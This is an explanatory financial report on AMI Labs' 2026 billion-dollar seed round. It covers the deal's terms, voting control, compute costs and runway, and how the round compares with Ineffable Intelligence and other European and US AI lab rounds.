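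A liquidation preference cannot recover money that AMI has already spent. If the company spent its cash on computing and salaries and found no buyer, the investors would be paid before other shareholders, but there would be very little left to pay them.

Another common protection, anti-dilution, gives investors more shares if the company later sells shares at a lower price than they paid. AMI's new investors paid about €3,000 per share, assuming there were a million shares before the round. If AMI later raised €500 million at €1,500 per share, the usual formula would multiply the investors' original price by (A + B) ÷ (A + C), where A is the number of existing shares (1.297 million), B is the number the new money would have bought at the old price (167,000) and C is the number it actually buys (333,000). The seed investors would receive about 11% more shares, as if they had originally paid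 about €2,693 per share. Most of the resulting dilution would fall on the founders and staff. Whether AMI's investors have this term is also unconfirmed.

### Who controls AMI?

The existing shareholders kept about 77% of AMI, enough for a voting majority even if every share carried one vote. The founders had also prepared for later rounds. In December 2025, they divided the company's million shares into ordinary shares and "SP preference shares", which carry ten votes each, according to The French Tech Journal.

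How much difference this makes depends on how many shares have the extra votes. Suppose the founders hold all of the million shares, and half of those have the extra votes. The founders would then have 5.5 million votes, and the new investors, with 297,000 ordinary shares, would have about 5% of the total despite owning 23% of the company. AMI could keep selling one-vote shares until the founders owned only about 15% of the company before they lost their majority, compared with 50% if all shares were ordinary. These figures assume that the December arrangement survived the round. It probably did, since the French Tech Journal interpreted the later filings as showing that the founders had kept strong control.

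Investors in venture deals can usually veto a few decisions, such as selling the company or creating new shares that rank above theirs, even if the founders hold a majority of the votes.

LeCun is the chairman, and the only investor the French Tech Journal identifies as a board member is Greycroft co-founder Dana Settle. A board seat gives an investor regular information about spending and a say in large decisions, which most of the other investors will not have. Alvarez told Tech.eu that Clegg would eventually sit on the boards of companies Hiro has backed, but did not say that AMI would be one of them.

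The founders were in a good position to ask for this much control. Hiro called the round "heavily oversubscribed", meaning investors offered more than AMI would accept. Hiro had an interest in saying so, but AMI did raise far more than it first asked for. The investors were also paying mainly for a small group of scientists who could leave, and outvoting LeCun would be of little use if he then resigned. The investors' best chance to change the terms will come when AMI needs more money, because new investors can refuse to invest until the founders give up some votes.

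## Why would a lab of twelve people need a billion dollars?

AMI raised $1.03 billion to hire a much larger staff and, above all, to pay for the processors that train its models. If each of the twelve employees it had in March cost $600,000 a year, the money would cover their pay for 143 years. How soon AMI has to raise more will depend mostly on how much computing it buys.

### What AMI plans to buy

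AMI didn't put a price on any of the three milestones in its December pitch deck:

- **Infrastructure and data:** AMI would build the engineering systems to train models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns) on more than 100 million videos.
- **Science:** It would settle on a method for designing world models, create benchmarks for comparing them, and build its first large model, AMI Video.
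- **Industrial partnerships:** AMI hoped that trials in factories, wearable devices and robots would start a "data flywheel", in which partners' data improves the models and better models attract more partners.

The benchmarks take a lot of work because a JEPA model's prediction is an abstract list of numbers. Anyone can watch a generated video and see whether a ball falls properly, but researchers have to test a JEPA prediction indirectly, for example by checking whether a robot that relies on it completes a task.

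The deck also gave each of the four offices its own responsibility: architectures, scaling, infrastructure and systems, or turning research into products. Four offices cost more to run than one, but they let AMI hire people who don't want to move. They also suit the existing team, since Saining Xie works in New York, Michael Rabbat in Montreal and Min Lin in Singapore, according to The French Tech Journal. LeCun praised Singapore's "talent pool" in remarks published by the Singapore Economic Development Board, and said AMI had partners there and elsewhere in Asia.

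LeCun told the news agency AFP that AMI would hire 20 to 30 people "in the very short term", according to Digital Journal's *French AI startup AMI announces $1 bn raised in funding*. That would have brought the staff to between 32 and 42. IO+'s *Europe’s $1B AI bet* (2026) reported a target of 50 within six months without giving a source. An undated staff list that The French Tech Journal compiled partly from LinkedIn has 27 names. Even 50 people at $600,000 each would cost only $30 million a year, or 3% of the round.

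### From research to partners to products

LeCun told AFP that AMI would spend its first year on research and development, and that talks with corporate partners could take place within six to twelve months. He said that within three to five years AMI would produce "fairly universal intelligent systems" for almost any task that needs an intelligent machine. The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn* (2026) also cited AFP but put the partner talks one to two years away. Six to twelve months is probably correct, since it appears in AFP's own article.

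LeBrun has said that AMI won't follow the usual start-up timetable, which The Next Web summed up as a product in three months and revenue in six. According to IO+, he said the team needed at least twelve months of fundamental research before it could introduce real-world applications. He also told WIRED that commercial applications could take years, heise online reported. In September 2026 Rabbat was still describing AMI as in a "research and building phase", according to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

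None of these statements gives a date for AMI's first revenue. That revenue could come well before a universal system, because AMI also plans to charge partners for transferring its technology to them.

AMI's first partner is Nabla, the medical software company that LeBrun ran before AMI. According to heise online, the idea is that language models sometimes make things up, which is dangerous in medicine, and a world model might represent real processes more faithfully. But Nabla is an odd choice, because writing up a consultation is mostly a language task, and AMI concedes that existing methods handle language very well. Healthcare also wasn't among the four main uses in the December deck, which were manufacturing, office automation, wearables and robotics. Nabla's close ties to LeBrun and LeCun probably explain the choice better than the technology does, so the partnership is weak evidence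 that outside customers want what AMI is building.

A later agreement is somewhat better evidence of outside interest. In October 2026, AMI signed memoranda of understanding with the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and Analog, a company G42 has invested in, according to TradeArabia's *G42 and Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs sign MoUs*. This was seven months after the funding announcement, within LeCun's six to twelve months. Such memoranda usually record an intention to work together and don't commit anyone to pay.

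### Why world models are expensive

Video takes up far more space than text. An hour of compressed video at modest quality is about one gigabyte, as much as a thousand long novels. LeCun's group at Meta trained its 2025 model, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, according to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies. At one gigabyte an hour, that is about a petabyte, or a million gigabytes.

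Storing this much video is fairly cheap. If AMI's 100 million videos lasted five minutes each, they would total about 8.3 million hours. At about one gigabyte per hour and a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, AMI would pay about $2 million a year to keep them.

The expensive part is training a model on video. One second of small, low-quality video, with four frames of 256 by 256 pixels in three colours, contains almost 800,000 numbers, while a person speaks two or three words in that time. Most of the numbers are of little use, because things like the wall behind a moving ball hardly change, but the model has to process them before it can learn to ignore them. JEPA saves some computation by not generating every pixel of the future, but it still has to process the video. A research lab also has to train many versions of a model to find out which design works.

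Companies usually rent the processors for this work. In 2026 an AI lab agreed to pay $32.2 million to use 504 of Nvidia's B200 chips for two years, according to the stock news site Rallies. This works out at about $32,000 per chip per year, or $3.65 an hour. Other companies' 2026 contracts show how much AMI's bill could vary:

- humans&, another new AI lab, uses a cluster of 1,000 Nvidia B300 chips, according to Disrupts' *DeepInfra and humans& deploy 1,000-GPU cluster for frontier AI*. At the B200 price this would cost $32 million a year, and the B300 is a newer chip that probably costs more.
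- Cohere, a Canadian company that makes language models for businesses, signed a five-year contract worth $525.6 million, or $105 million a year, as reported in Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*.
- Reflection, which makes open models, signed a $1 billion deal with the cloud company Nebius. It was Reflection's second large computing deal in a month, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reflection signs a $1bn AI compute deal with Nebius*. That one contract is worth almost as much as AMI's whole round.

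Meta's five-year agreement with Nebius is worth up to $27 billion, according to The Tech Capital. That is up to $5.4 billion a year, so AMI's entire round would pay for about ten weeks of it. AMI therefore can't outspend the largest companies, and its plan depends on JEPA needing much less computing than their methods do. The deck gives some reason to think AMI expects this, since the models in it have billions of parameters, while the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

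AMI also has to compete with these companies for researchers. In June 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told employees that Altman was exaggerating. Ten bonuses of that size would use up nearly all the money AMI raised. AMI can offer shares instead. IO+ reported that AMI also intends to publish its findings and release much of its code, which matters to many academics.

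### How long would $1.03 billion last?

If AMI grew to 100 people who each cost $600,000 a year, including taxes, equipment and office space, its staff would cost $60 million a year. If it also spent $150 million a year on computing, its total spending would be $210 million a year, and $1.03 billion would last about 4.9 years.

Both inputs are guesses, because AMI has disclosed neither its pay nor its computing contracts. The table keeps staff costs at $60 million and varies only the computing bill. It excludes revenue and interest, and the number of chips is based on the price in the B200 contract.

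| Computing per year | B200 chips this would rent | Total spending per year | Runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 million | 1,000 | $92 million | 11.2 years |
| $105 million (Cohere's contract) | 3,300 | $165 million | 6.2 years |
| $150 million | 4,700 | $210 million | 4.9 years |
| $300 million | 9,400 | $360 million | 2.9 years |
| $500 million | 15,700 | $560 million | 1.8 years |

Staff costs affect the runway less than computing costs do. If AMI spends $150 million a year on computing, doubling the staff to 200 would shorten the runway from 4.9 years to 3.8, while doubling the computing bill would shorten it to 2.9. AMI's headcount is also easier to guess than its computing use, since a lab of 100 researchers could reasonably rent 1,000 chips or 10,000, depending on how well its early experiments go.

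Real spending would start low and rise. Suppose AMI had 50 people and spent $50 million on computing in its first year, for a total of $80 million. If it then had 100 people and spent $150 million on computing in the second year, 150 people and $250 million in the third, and 200 people and $400 million in the fourth, the $1.03 billion would run out after 3.8 years.

Two smaller adjustments roughly cancel out. If investors had paid only 94% of the $1.03 billion, which is one reading of the filings The French Tech Journal described, AMI would have about $60 million less. Interest of 3% on a billion dollars would bring in about $30 million in the first year and less each year after that.

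LeCun's timeline of three to five years for universal systems would end between March 2029 and March 2031. If AMI spent $210 million a year, its money would run out in February 2031, just before the later date, and it would have to start looking for new investors perhaps a year earlier. With 100 staff, it could spend $283 million a year on computing if the money had to last three years, but only $146 million if it had to last five.

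AMI first asked for €500 million, or about $580 million, which would have lasted 2.8 years at the same rate and run out before the earlier of LeCun's dates. With the larger round, AMI could reach that date without raising another round, provided its computing bill stays well below $300 million a year.

### Why raise several years of money at once?

Raising money in stages suits a start-up that can show progress every year or two, which AMI may not be able to do. Its research might produce nothing impressive in the second year and a breakthrough in the third, and an investor deciding in the second year whether to fund it couldn't tell it from research that was failing.

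Raising the money in two parts would have been better for the founders only if the company did well in between. Suppose AMI had raised €500 million at a pre-money valuation of €3 billion and the remaining €390 million two years later. If the pre-money valuation had risen to €7 billion by then, the existing shareholders would have ended up with 81% of the company instead of the 77% they have now. If it had fallen to €1.75 billion, they would have ended up with 70%. AMI might also have found no investors for the second round, which would have been far worse for them than losing a few percentage points. By selling more shares at the start, the founders gave up the chance of a larger stake in return for protection against a bad second year.

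A large round also helps a lab convince computing suppliers that it can pay them. Cohere's contract runs for five years, and the lab that rented the 504 chips had to pay $7.5 million upfront, almost a quarter of the total. A cloud company would hesitate to reserve thousands of chips for a customer with no revenue and eighteen months of cash. Researchers considering leaving a secure job at Google or Meta also need to know that the lab will still be able to pay for their experiments in three years.

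Investors lose the protection of staged funding unless they agreed to pay in instalments, and AMI has not announced that they did. They also can't be sure that a billion dollars is enough. World Labs, the American world-model company founded by Fei-Fei Li, raised about the same amount in February 2026 and already had a product, but on 28 September it agreed to join the chipmaker AMD. World Labs (2026) didn't mention a shortage of money, but said it needed to scale up and get "closer to the hardware".

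## Was it Europe's largest seed round, and how does it compare with other European AI rounds?

AMI's round was Europe's largest seed round when the company announced it on 10 March 2026, but the London lab Ineffable Intelligence announced a $1.1 billion seed round on 27 April. AMI's round is still the largest by a company in the European Union. Several older European AI companies raised more than AMI in 2026, but most of them already had products or customers.

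### Was the record claim true?

Tech.eu quoted LeCun as calling the deal "one of the largest seeds ever, probably the largest for a European company". It wasn't the largest in the world, because the American company Thinking Machines Lab had raised more. Some journalists dropped the "probably". CryptoRank's *World model AI lab AMI raises Europe's largest seed round*, apparently a copy of a Crunchbase News article, stated the European record as fact and cited Crunchbase's data.

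AMI's round was almost certainly Europe's largest seed round, because no known European seed round had come close. According to press reports at the time, Mistral AI, a Paris company that makes language models, raised about €105 million in June 2023, and H Company, another Paris AI lab, raised $220 million in 2024. AMI raised more than eight times as much as Mistral and almost five times as much as H Company.

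AMI's round was a sudden jump in the size of European seed rounds. The largest in 2025 was $70 million, raised by the French voice-model company Gradium, according to Tech.eu's *From idea to impact* (2026). All European tech seed rounds that year came to just over €2.4 billion, so AMI's round was equal to more than a third of that total. The second-largest seed round in the first quarter of 2026 was €40 million, raised by the Dutch defence company Onodrim Industries, according to Tech.eu's *Europe's biggest seed rounds of Q1 2026* (2026).

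### What counts as a seed round?

The record depends on which rounds count as seed rounds, and companies have some say in that. Data providers such as PitchBook and Crunchbase collect deals from press releases, news reports and official filings. If a company announces a seed round, they usually record it as one. If it doesn't name the stage, they judge from its age, its earlier rounds and the amount raised.

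AMI announced the deal as a seed round, and PitchBook and Tech.eu's funding database, in its entry *Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI)*, list it as one. Both probably took the label from AMI, so their agreement is weak evidence that it was the right one. If LeCun had called the same deal a Series A, the investors would have paid the same price for the same shares, but the deal would not have been reported as a record seed round.

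The seed label can also mislead people who use the databases. Tech.eu's entry gives AMI a score of 28 for how likely it is to raise another round, compared with a base rate of 44% for seed-stage companies. Most of those companies raised a few million euros at most and will need more money soon if they survive. AMI might not need any for several years, so its chance of raising another round soon is a poor measure of how well it is doing.

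Other recent deals were harder to classify. Recursive Superintelligence, another new AI lab that EY counts as British, raised €555 million in May 2026. Tech.eu's *AI funding in 2026* (2026) lists the round's stage as "Other". PitchBook lists an early-stage round of more than €1 billion for Cloover, a German clean energy and finance company, but Rajan and Allaway noted that only €22 million of this was a Series A sale of shares and the rest was debt. Cloover's Series A was one of the largest in European history only if the debt counts.

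A company usually counts as European if its headquarters are in Europe, so AMI qualifies even though three of its four offices are elsewhere. PitchBook also includes Israel in its European figures. Ineffable is British, which makes it European but outside the EU, so AMI still holds the EU record.

### How Ineffable Intelligence took the record

David Silver, who founded Ineffable, used to lead reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trial and error to earn a reward that its developers define. Silver worked on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, and on AlphaStar, which did much the same in the video game StarCraft II.

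Ineffable is about a month older than AMI. In *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, Kahn (2026) found from British company records that the entrepreneur Geordie Rose had set it up in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind. Cooley, the company's law firm, gave the terms of its round in *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026).

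| | AMI Labs | Ineffable Intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 10 March 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Amount | $1.03 billion | $1.1 billion |
| Pre-money valuation | $3.5 billion | $4.0 billion |
| Post-money valuation | $4.53 billion | $5.1 billion |
| Share sold | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Lead investors | Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital, Bezos Expeditions | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed Venture Partners |
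| State-linked investors | Bpifrance, Temasek | Sovereign AI, British Business Bank |
| Research approach | World models that learn largely from video and other sensor data | Reinforcement learning from the system's own experience |

Ineffable raised about 7% more than AMI in dollars. In euros the gap was about 5%, because the dollar had weakened slightly. EU-Startups' *Ineffable Intelligence lands historic $1.1 billion Seed round at $5.1 billion valuation* (2026) converted Ineffable's round to €937 million, compared with AMI's €890 million. Ineffable's round was larger even allowing for rounding, since a figure that rounds to $1.1 billion is at least $1.05 billion.

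Ineffable had taken outside money before its seed round, but that is a poor reason to disqualify it from the record. Kahn wrote that Flying Fish, an American venture capital firm, was the company's first investor and also took part in the seed round. AMI might still hold the record if a seed round had to be the first money from outsiders, but many companies raise a small pre-seed round and still call the next one their seed.

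The two labs were probably raising money at the same time. An undated issue of the newsletter Scaling Europe reported that Ineffable was raising $1 billion at a $4 billion valuation, and called this Europe's largest seed round. AMI's round was larger than $1 billion, so the issue most likely came out before AMI's announcement. Ineffable ended up raising $1.1 billion, at the same valuation if the reported $4 billion was pre-money. The additional $100 million made its round larger than AMI's, but there is no evidence that Ineffable raised it for that reason.

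The similarity of the deals is more informative than the small difference in size. The labs have different scientific plans and almost entirely different lead investors, yet each sold a little over a fifth of itself for slightly more than a billion dollars. This suggests that in early 2026 there was something like a going rate for a new lab with a very famous founder. AMI's price therefore reflected more than the enthusiasm of investors who already knew LeCun or LeBrun. The details of JEPA probably didn't affect the price much either, since a lab with a completely different method got a slightly higher one.

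### Ineffable's investors and research

Both of Ineffable's lead investors are American venture capital firms, while three of AMI's five co-leads are European. Ineffable's other backers include Index, Google, EQT, DST Global and Nvidia, according to UKTN's *Ineffable Intelligence secures £814m seed round*. Nvidia also invested in AMI. Quartz, citing The Next Web, reported that Nvidia's venture arm put at least $250 million into Ineffable. That would be 23% of the round and more than four times the roughly $58 million that Hiro invested as a co-lead of AMI's round.

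Google invested in Ineffable, whose founder had just left Google, but Meta did not invest in LeCun's lab. In July, Ineffable announced a partnership with Google Cloud for computing power, so some of Google's investment is likely to return to Google as revenue, much as some of Nvidia's investment in AMI would if AMI bought Nvidia's chips.

The British government took part through its Sovereign AI initiative, which invests in British AI companies alongside the British Business Bank, a state-owned development bank. Muvija M reported for Reuters that the bank had separately invested $20 million, which was 1.8% of the round and bought about 0.4% of the company. The amounts that Sovereign AI contributed and that Bpifrance put into AMI are not public. Unless they were very large, the British and French governments were minor investors, and each gained mostly a connection to a company it hopes will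 stay in its country and grow.

Ineffable wants to build a "superlearner" that would discover knowledge from its own experience, without relying on human-produced data. AMI also thinks human-written text isn't enough, but it starts from recordings of the world. Suppose each lab wanted a robot to stack boxes. With Ineffable's method, the robot would try many ways of stacking, earn a reward whenever the pile stayed up, and gradually repeat what worked. With AMI's method, a model would first learn from video how boxes slide and tip over, and the robot would use the model's predictions to choose a movement before touching anything.

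Trial and error works best where attempts are cheap and easy to score, as in a game. Training a robot by having it drop ten thousand boxes is slow and expensive. AMI's method avoids most of that time and expense but depends on the model's predictions being good enough to act on. A reinforcement learning system can also combine the two methods by practising inside a world model instead of a real warehouse. One lab's success would therefore not prove the other wrong, and Nvidia did not contradict itself by backing both.

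### Has any later seed round been larger?

On 7 September 2026, Kahn still described Ineffable's seed round as Europe's largest. Tech.eu's list of the year's largest European AI rounds, which runs to 18 November, contains no larger seed round, and AMI's is the second largest on the list.

The nearest challenger is Emulate, a British company that also builds world models. In mid-September, Dina (2026) reported in *Former DeepMind world-model researchers’ startup Emulate in talks to raise $700M* that the company was in advanced talks for a seed round of up to $700 million, led by Index Ventures and Lightspeed. Even the full amount would be about a third less than AMI raised. Emulate doesn't appear on Tech.eu's November list, which includes rounds as small as €423 million, so it had probably not announced a completed deal of that size by then.

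Emulate's reported valuation is more relevant to AMI than its place in the ranking. The Financial Times reported a pre-money valuation of $3.7 billion, while Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking one of $3 billion. Investors would get 15.9% of the company at the higher valuation and 18.9% at the lower. Three researchers from DeepMind's world-model team had founded Emulate the month before. One of them, Jack Parker-Holder, was a principal researcher on Genie 3, which generates interactive 3D environments from a text prompt.

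AMI's December pitch deck listed Genie as a rival. If the deal goes through on either set of terms, investors will have valued a rival approach to world models roughly as highly as AMI's. This would support the idea that AMI's price was normal for its field, but would also give AMI a well-funded competitor in Europe.

### Larger rounds by older companies

AMI's round was the fifth largest in Europe in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rajan and Allaway, and would have been fourth if Cloover's debt were not counted. It was eighth by amount, just behind Ineffable's, on the accounting firm EY's (2026) list of ten large European rounds from the first half of the year. The table compares it with other large European AI rounds, with a dash where EY and PitchBook list an amount but no valuation.

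| Company | Date | Stage | Amount | Valuation | Business at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black Forest Labs | Late 2025 | Series B | $300 million | $3.25 billion | Flux image models |
| Wayve | February 2026 | Late stage | €1.27 billion | — | Software for self-driving cars |
| Nscale | March 2026 | Late stage | €1.70 billion | — | Computing services for AI |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | Seed | €890 million | €3.89 billion (post-money) | Research, with no product |
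| NEURA Robotics | March 2026 | Late stage | €1.5 billion | €5 billion (post-money) | Robots |
| Isomorphic Labs | First half of 2026 | Series B | €1.80 billion | — | Drug discovery with AI |
| Helsing | July 2026 | Series D or later | €1.6 billion | — | Defence software and drones |
| Mistral AI | September 2026 | Series D | €3.0 billion | €21.3 billion | Language models and computing for businesses and governments |

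Sources disagree on some of the amounts. EY gives €1.02 billion for Wayve and €1.22 billion for NEURA, both about a fifth lower than PitchBook's figures. It also lists €1.03 billion for Helsing in the first half of the year, whereas Tech.eu records €1.6 billion in July. Such differences can arise when some of the money is debt, or when investors promise it but pay later. Even on the lower figures, all three companies raised more than AMI.

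The companies in the table needed the money for different things. Nscale has to buy processors before it can rent them out, and Wayve has to test its software in cars. Wayve's investors include Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis, which could use the software in their own vehicles. AMI hopes to have industrial customers like these eventually, but it raised its €890 million before it had anything for them to test.

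Black Forest Labs, from Freiburg in Germany, is the closest match to AMI by valuation. Fortune's *AI startup that has quietly become one of Europe's most valuable companies* (2026) reported that it raised $300 million at a $3.25 billion valuation, about 18 months after its founding. If that valuation included the new money, investors valued AMI 39% higher, at $4.53 billion, and gave it more than three times as much cash. Without the new money, the gap shrinks to 19%, with AMI at $3.5 billion and Black Forest Labs at $2.95 billion. That is still a large premium, since AMI had no product and people were already using Black Forest Labs' Flux models to generate images.

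Mistral started with far less money than AMI and raised more as it grew. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion in a round led by ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines (Palchynska and Koncerewicz, *Top European funding rounds closed in September 2025*, 2025). A year later it raised another €3 billion at a valuation of €21.3 billion (Journal du Net, *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros*, 2026). Stanciuc's *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation* (2026) reports that Samsung led this round, with the European Commission's Scaleup Europe Fund as co-lead, and calls it Europe's largest equity round in tech.

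If that valuation is post-money, Mistral sold 14.1% of the company for €3 billion, while AMI sold 22.9% for €890 million. At Mistral's valuation, AMI would have sold only about 4% to raise the same amount. Mistral could get these terms because it already had three years of models and sales. AMI's founders gave up a much larger share of their company to raise several years of money at once.

Mistral also borrowed $830 million in the first half of 2026 to buy 13,800 Nvidia processors for its first data centre in France, according to Tech.eu's *France's top funded tech companies in H1 2026* (2026). That is about four-fifths of what AMI raised, and Mistral gave up no shares for it. Lenders generally want revenue, or assets they can sell if the borrower fails. A research lab that rents its processors has neither, so AMI had little choice but to sell shares.

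Mistral's record was short-lived too. On 17 November, 70 days after the announcement, Tech.eu reported that Isomorphic Labs had raised $5 billion, nearly five times AMI's round, in a Series C led by Sequoia and Greenoaks (headline in *Investment in European startups surges to $81BN, but Europe faces challenges*, Tech.eu, 2026). By the end of 2026, a billion-dollar round was no longer exceptional for a European AI company, though AMI's was exceptional for a company at its stage.

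### How much of Europe's AI funding was it?

AMI's round made up between 7% and 32% of the money raised by European AI companies in the first quarter, depending on the source. The percentages below use each source's own figure for the round, which ranges from €883 million to €890 million because of currency conversion.

| Total | Source | Amount | AMI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| European venture capital, first quarter | Rajan and Allaway | €21.9 billion | 4.0% |
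| European tech funding, first quarter | Tech.eu | €20.2 billion | 4.4% |
| European AI, first quarter | Rajan and Allaway | €13.4 billion | 6.6% |
| European AI, first quarter | Tech.eu | €2.8 billion | 32% |
| European seed rounds, first quarter | Tech.eu | €1.4 billion | 63% |
| French start-ups, first half | EY | €4.58 billion | 19% |
| French software and AI, first half | EY | €1.74 billion | 51% |

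The two AI totals differ so much because the sources define an AI company differently. PitchBook lets a company belong to several categories and includes any that use AI, so its total covers Nscale, Wayve, NEURA and even Cloover. Tech.eu appears to give each company one main sector, so its AI total comes closer to covering only companies whose main business is AI. It leaves out those four companies and counts Isomorphic under healthcare.

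Tech.eu's quarterly figure also includes debt. Without Mistral's loan of about €720 million, AMI's share would be 43%. That share better describes AMI's importance among European companies that develop AI models, while 6.6% is more useful for describing its importance to investors interested in any kind of AI.

This one deal makes up a large share of recent French start-up funding. French start-ups raised €1.2 billion in the week of the announcement, almost three-quarters of it by AMI, according to The French Tech Journal's *French Tech Funding Wire March 16*. EY found that French start-ups raised 65% more in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier; without AMI, the increase would have been 33%. The number of French deals fell by 10% over the same period, so the growth came from a few companies raising very large sums.

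Seed funding was just as concentrated. By Tech.eu's count, European AI companies had raised €2.4 billion in seed rounds in 2026 by 18 November, and AMI and Ineffable accounted for 76% of it. European AI seed funding had soared, but with so much of it going to two companies, the increase is almost no guide for a typical founder looking for €2 million.

### Is the round a sign of European strength?

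IO+ described AMI's round as a challenge to American dominance in AI. EY's Franck Sebag called the half-year one of "technological sovereignty", which usually means a region's ability to develop important technology without depending on others. EY cited AMI's round as an example of investors now backing companies with a strong technological lead and worldwide ambitions.

This has some merit, since LeCun put the headquarters in Paris and raised more than a billion dollars there, even though he had spent twelve years at an American company and teaches in New York. Ineffable did the same in London seven weeks later. S&P Global (2026) also found that private equity and venture capital firms based in the EU invested $6.8 billion in local AI companies in 2025, 83% more than the year before. Europe-based firms invested more in AI at home than in the United States.

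However, that $6.8 billion was spread over 392 deals, and AMI's round alone equals 15% of it. European funds would have struggled to supply many rounds of this size on their own. Foreign investors played a large part in both record seed rounds, and Nvidia has joined more European AI rounds in 2026 than any other investor, according to Tech.eu. Mistral is a better example of European investment, since a Dutch company led its 2025 round and an EU fund co-led the next.

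European AI companies also still raise far less than American ones. Almost 80% of the roughly $270 billion that venture investors put into AI in 2025 went to North America and 13.6% went to Europe, according to Fortune. The gap appears to have grown in 2026, based on Rajan and Allaway's figures. By 20 March, investors had put €181.5 billion into American AI companies that year, about 14 times the €12.7 billion they had put into European ones, which includes AMI's round.

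Foreign money is not necessarily a sign of weakness, since Sequoia and Bezos Expeditions could have invested anywhere and chose labs in London and Paris. Foreign shareholders do take some of the profit abroad, but less than the size of the round suggests. Suppose AMI became worth €38.9 billion, ten times its post-money valuation, and sold no more shares. The seed investors would own €8.9 billion of it. If half their money came from outside Europe, foreign investors would have €4.45 billion, while the founders and other existing shareholders would have €30 billion. Where most of the wealth ended up would depend on where those shareholders lived, and several of AMI's founders work in North America.

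Where a lab spends its money matters at least as much as who owns it. AMI will probably spend most of its money on computing, and the leading supplier of AI processors is Nvidia, an American company. Mistral's $830 million loan went towards Nvidia's processors, and Ineffable gets computing power from Google. European labs can raise all their money from European investors and still send much of it to the United States. They would need European suppliers to avoid this. That is one reason a company like Nscale may matter more to European independence than another well-funded lab, although Nvidia has invested in Nscale too.

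The other concern is control, where AMI is in a fairly strong position because its founders kept most of the votes. No single foreign investor can move the company out of France or force a sale, but the founders could still choose to sell. DeepMind was an independent British company until Google bought it in 2014, and under American ownership it did some of the most important AI research in the world. It also trained Silver and the founders of Emulate, so Britain kept some of the benefit.

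## How does it compare with large US seed rounds for labs led by researchers?

When AMI announced its seed round in March 2026, it was the second largest in the world, after the $2 billion that Thinking Machines Lab, a San Francisco company, raised in 2025. By December AMI's round was fourth. Investors seem to have valued AMI slightly lower than most American labs of similar standing, and AMI sold a larger share of itself than nearly all of them did.

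### Ten large early rounds

All ten companies in the table below are researcher-led labs, meaning new AI companies that raised their early funding mainly on the reputation of their founding scientists. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist at Google, runs Discovery Loop, which aims to solve problems in science and engineering with AI. World Labs is Fei-Fei Li's world-model company. Periodic Labs applies AI to laboratory science, Unconventional AI designs energy-efficient chips modelled on biological neurons, and Flapping Airplanes is trying to train AI with less data and computing. humans& is working on AI that helps people collaborate, and Recursive Superintelligence is working on AI that improves itself.

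| Company | Announced | Amount | Stage | Reported valuation | Share sold | Age and staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Labs | September 2024 | $230 million | Launch funding | Just over $1 billion | 19–23% | Under a year |
| SSI | September 2024 | $1.0 billion | First round | About $5 billion | 17–20% | 3 months, 10 people |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2.0 billion | Seed or "early-stage" | $12 billion | 14–17% | 5 months, about 30 people at launch |
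| Periodic Labs | September 2025 | $300 million | Seed | — | — | Under a year |
| Unconventional AI | December 2025 | $475 million | Seed | $4.5 billion | 10–11% | Under a year |
| humans& | January 2026 | $480 million | Seed | $4.48 billion | 10–11% | Under a year |
| AMI Labs | March 2026 | $1.03 billion | Seed | $4.53 billion (post-money) | 22.7% | 3 months, 12 people |
| Recursive Superintelligence | May 2026 | About $650 million | Disputed | $4.65 billion (unconfirmed) | 12–14% | — |
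| Flapping Airplanes | October 2026 | $1.0 billion | Later round | $6 billion | 14–17% | About a year, about 24 people |
| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Seed | Not disclosed | — | 3 months, 43 people |

None of these companies is known to have had a product on sale when it raised the money. The share sold is a range where it is unclear from reports whether the valuation is pre-money or post-money. For example, Thinking Machines sold 14.3% if its $12 billion valuation was pre-money (2 ÷ 14) and 16.7% if it was post-money (2 ÷ 12).

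These figures vary in reliability. Dean gave Discovery Loop's amount and headcount himself in *Our Seed Round* (2026). The SSI figures come from IT之家's *英伟达投资OpenAI联合创始人苏茨克维AI实验室SSI* (2026), a Chinese summary of earlier reports. The valuations of World Labs, Unconventional AI and humans& come from press reports at the time of each round. For Recursive, EY's figure of €555 million converts to about $650 million, but the valuation is much less reliable. *Global AI Funding Tracker* (2026), an automated digest, lists "$4.65B" next to the company's name without explanation. This is probably the post-money valuation, since it equals a pre-money valuation of $4.0 billion plus $650 million.

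The seed label is no more reliable in America than in Europe. McKay, in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*, used it for Thinking Machines, while other reports used the vaguer "early-stage". Tech.eu lists Recursive's round as "Other". Seed rounds are normally smaller than Series A rounds, but in January 2026 humans& raised $480 million and called it a seed round, while the chip-design company Ricursive Intelligence raised $300 million and called it a Series A, according to Fortune (2026). (Ricursive and Recursive are different companies.)

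### AMI's place in the world ranking

On the day of the announcement, O'Brien and O'Reilly-Durand's French Tech Journal newsletter, *La Machine #67*, called AMI's deal "the second-largest seed round in history". At the end of March, CryptoRank republished a Crunchbase News list of at least 12 seed rounds of $100 million or more from the previous six months. AMI's was the largest, more than twice the size of the next. Most of the companies combined AI with the physical world in some way. Investors were already putting a lot of money into AMI's field when LeCun approached them.

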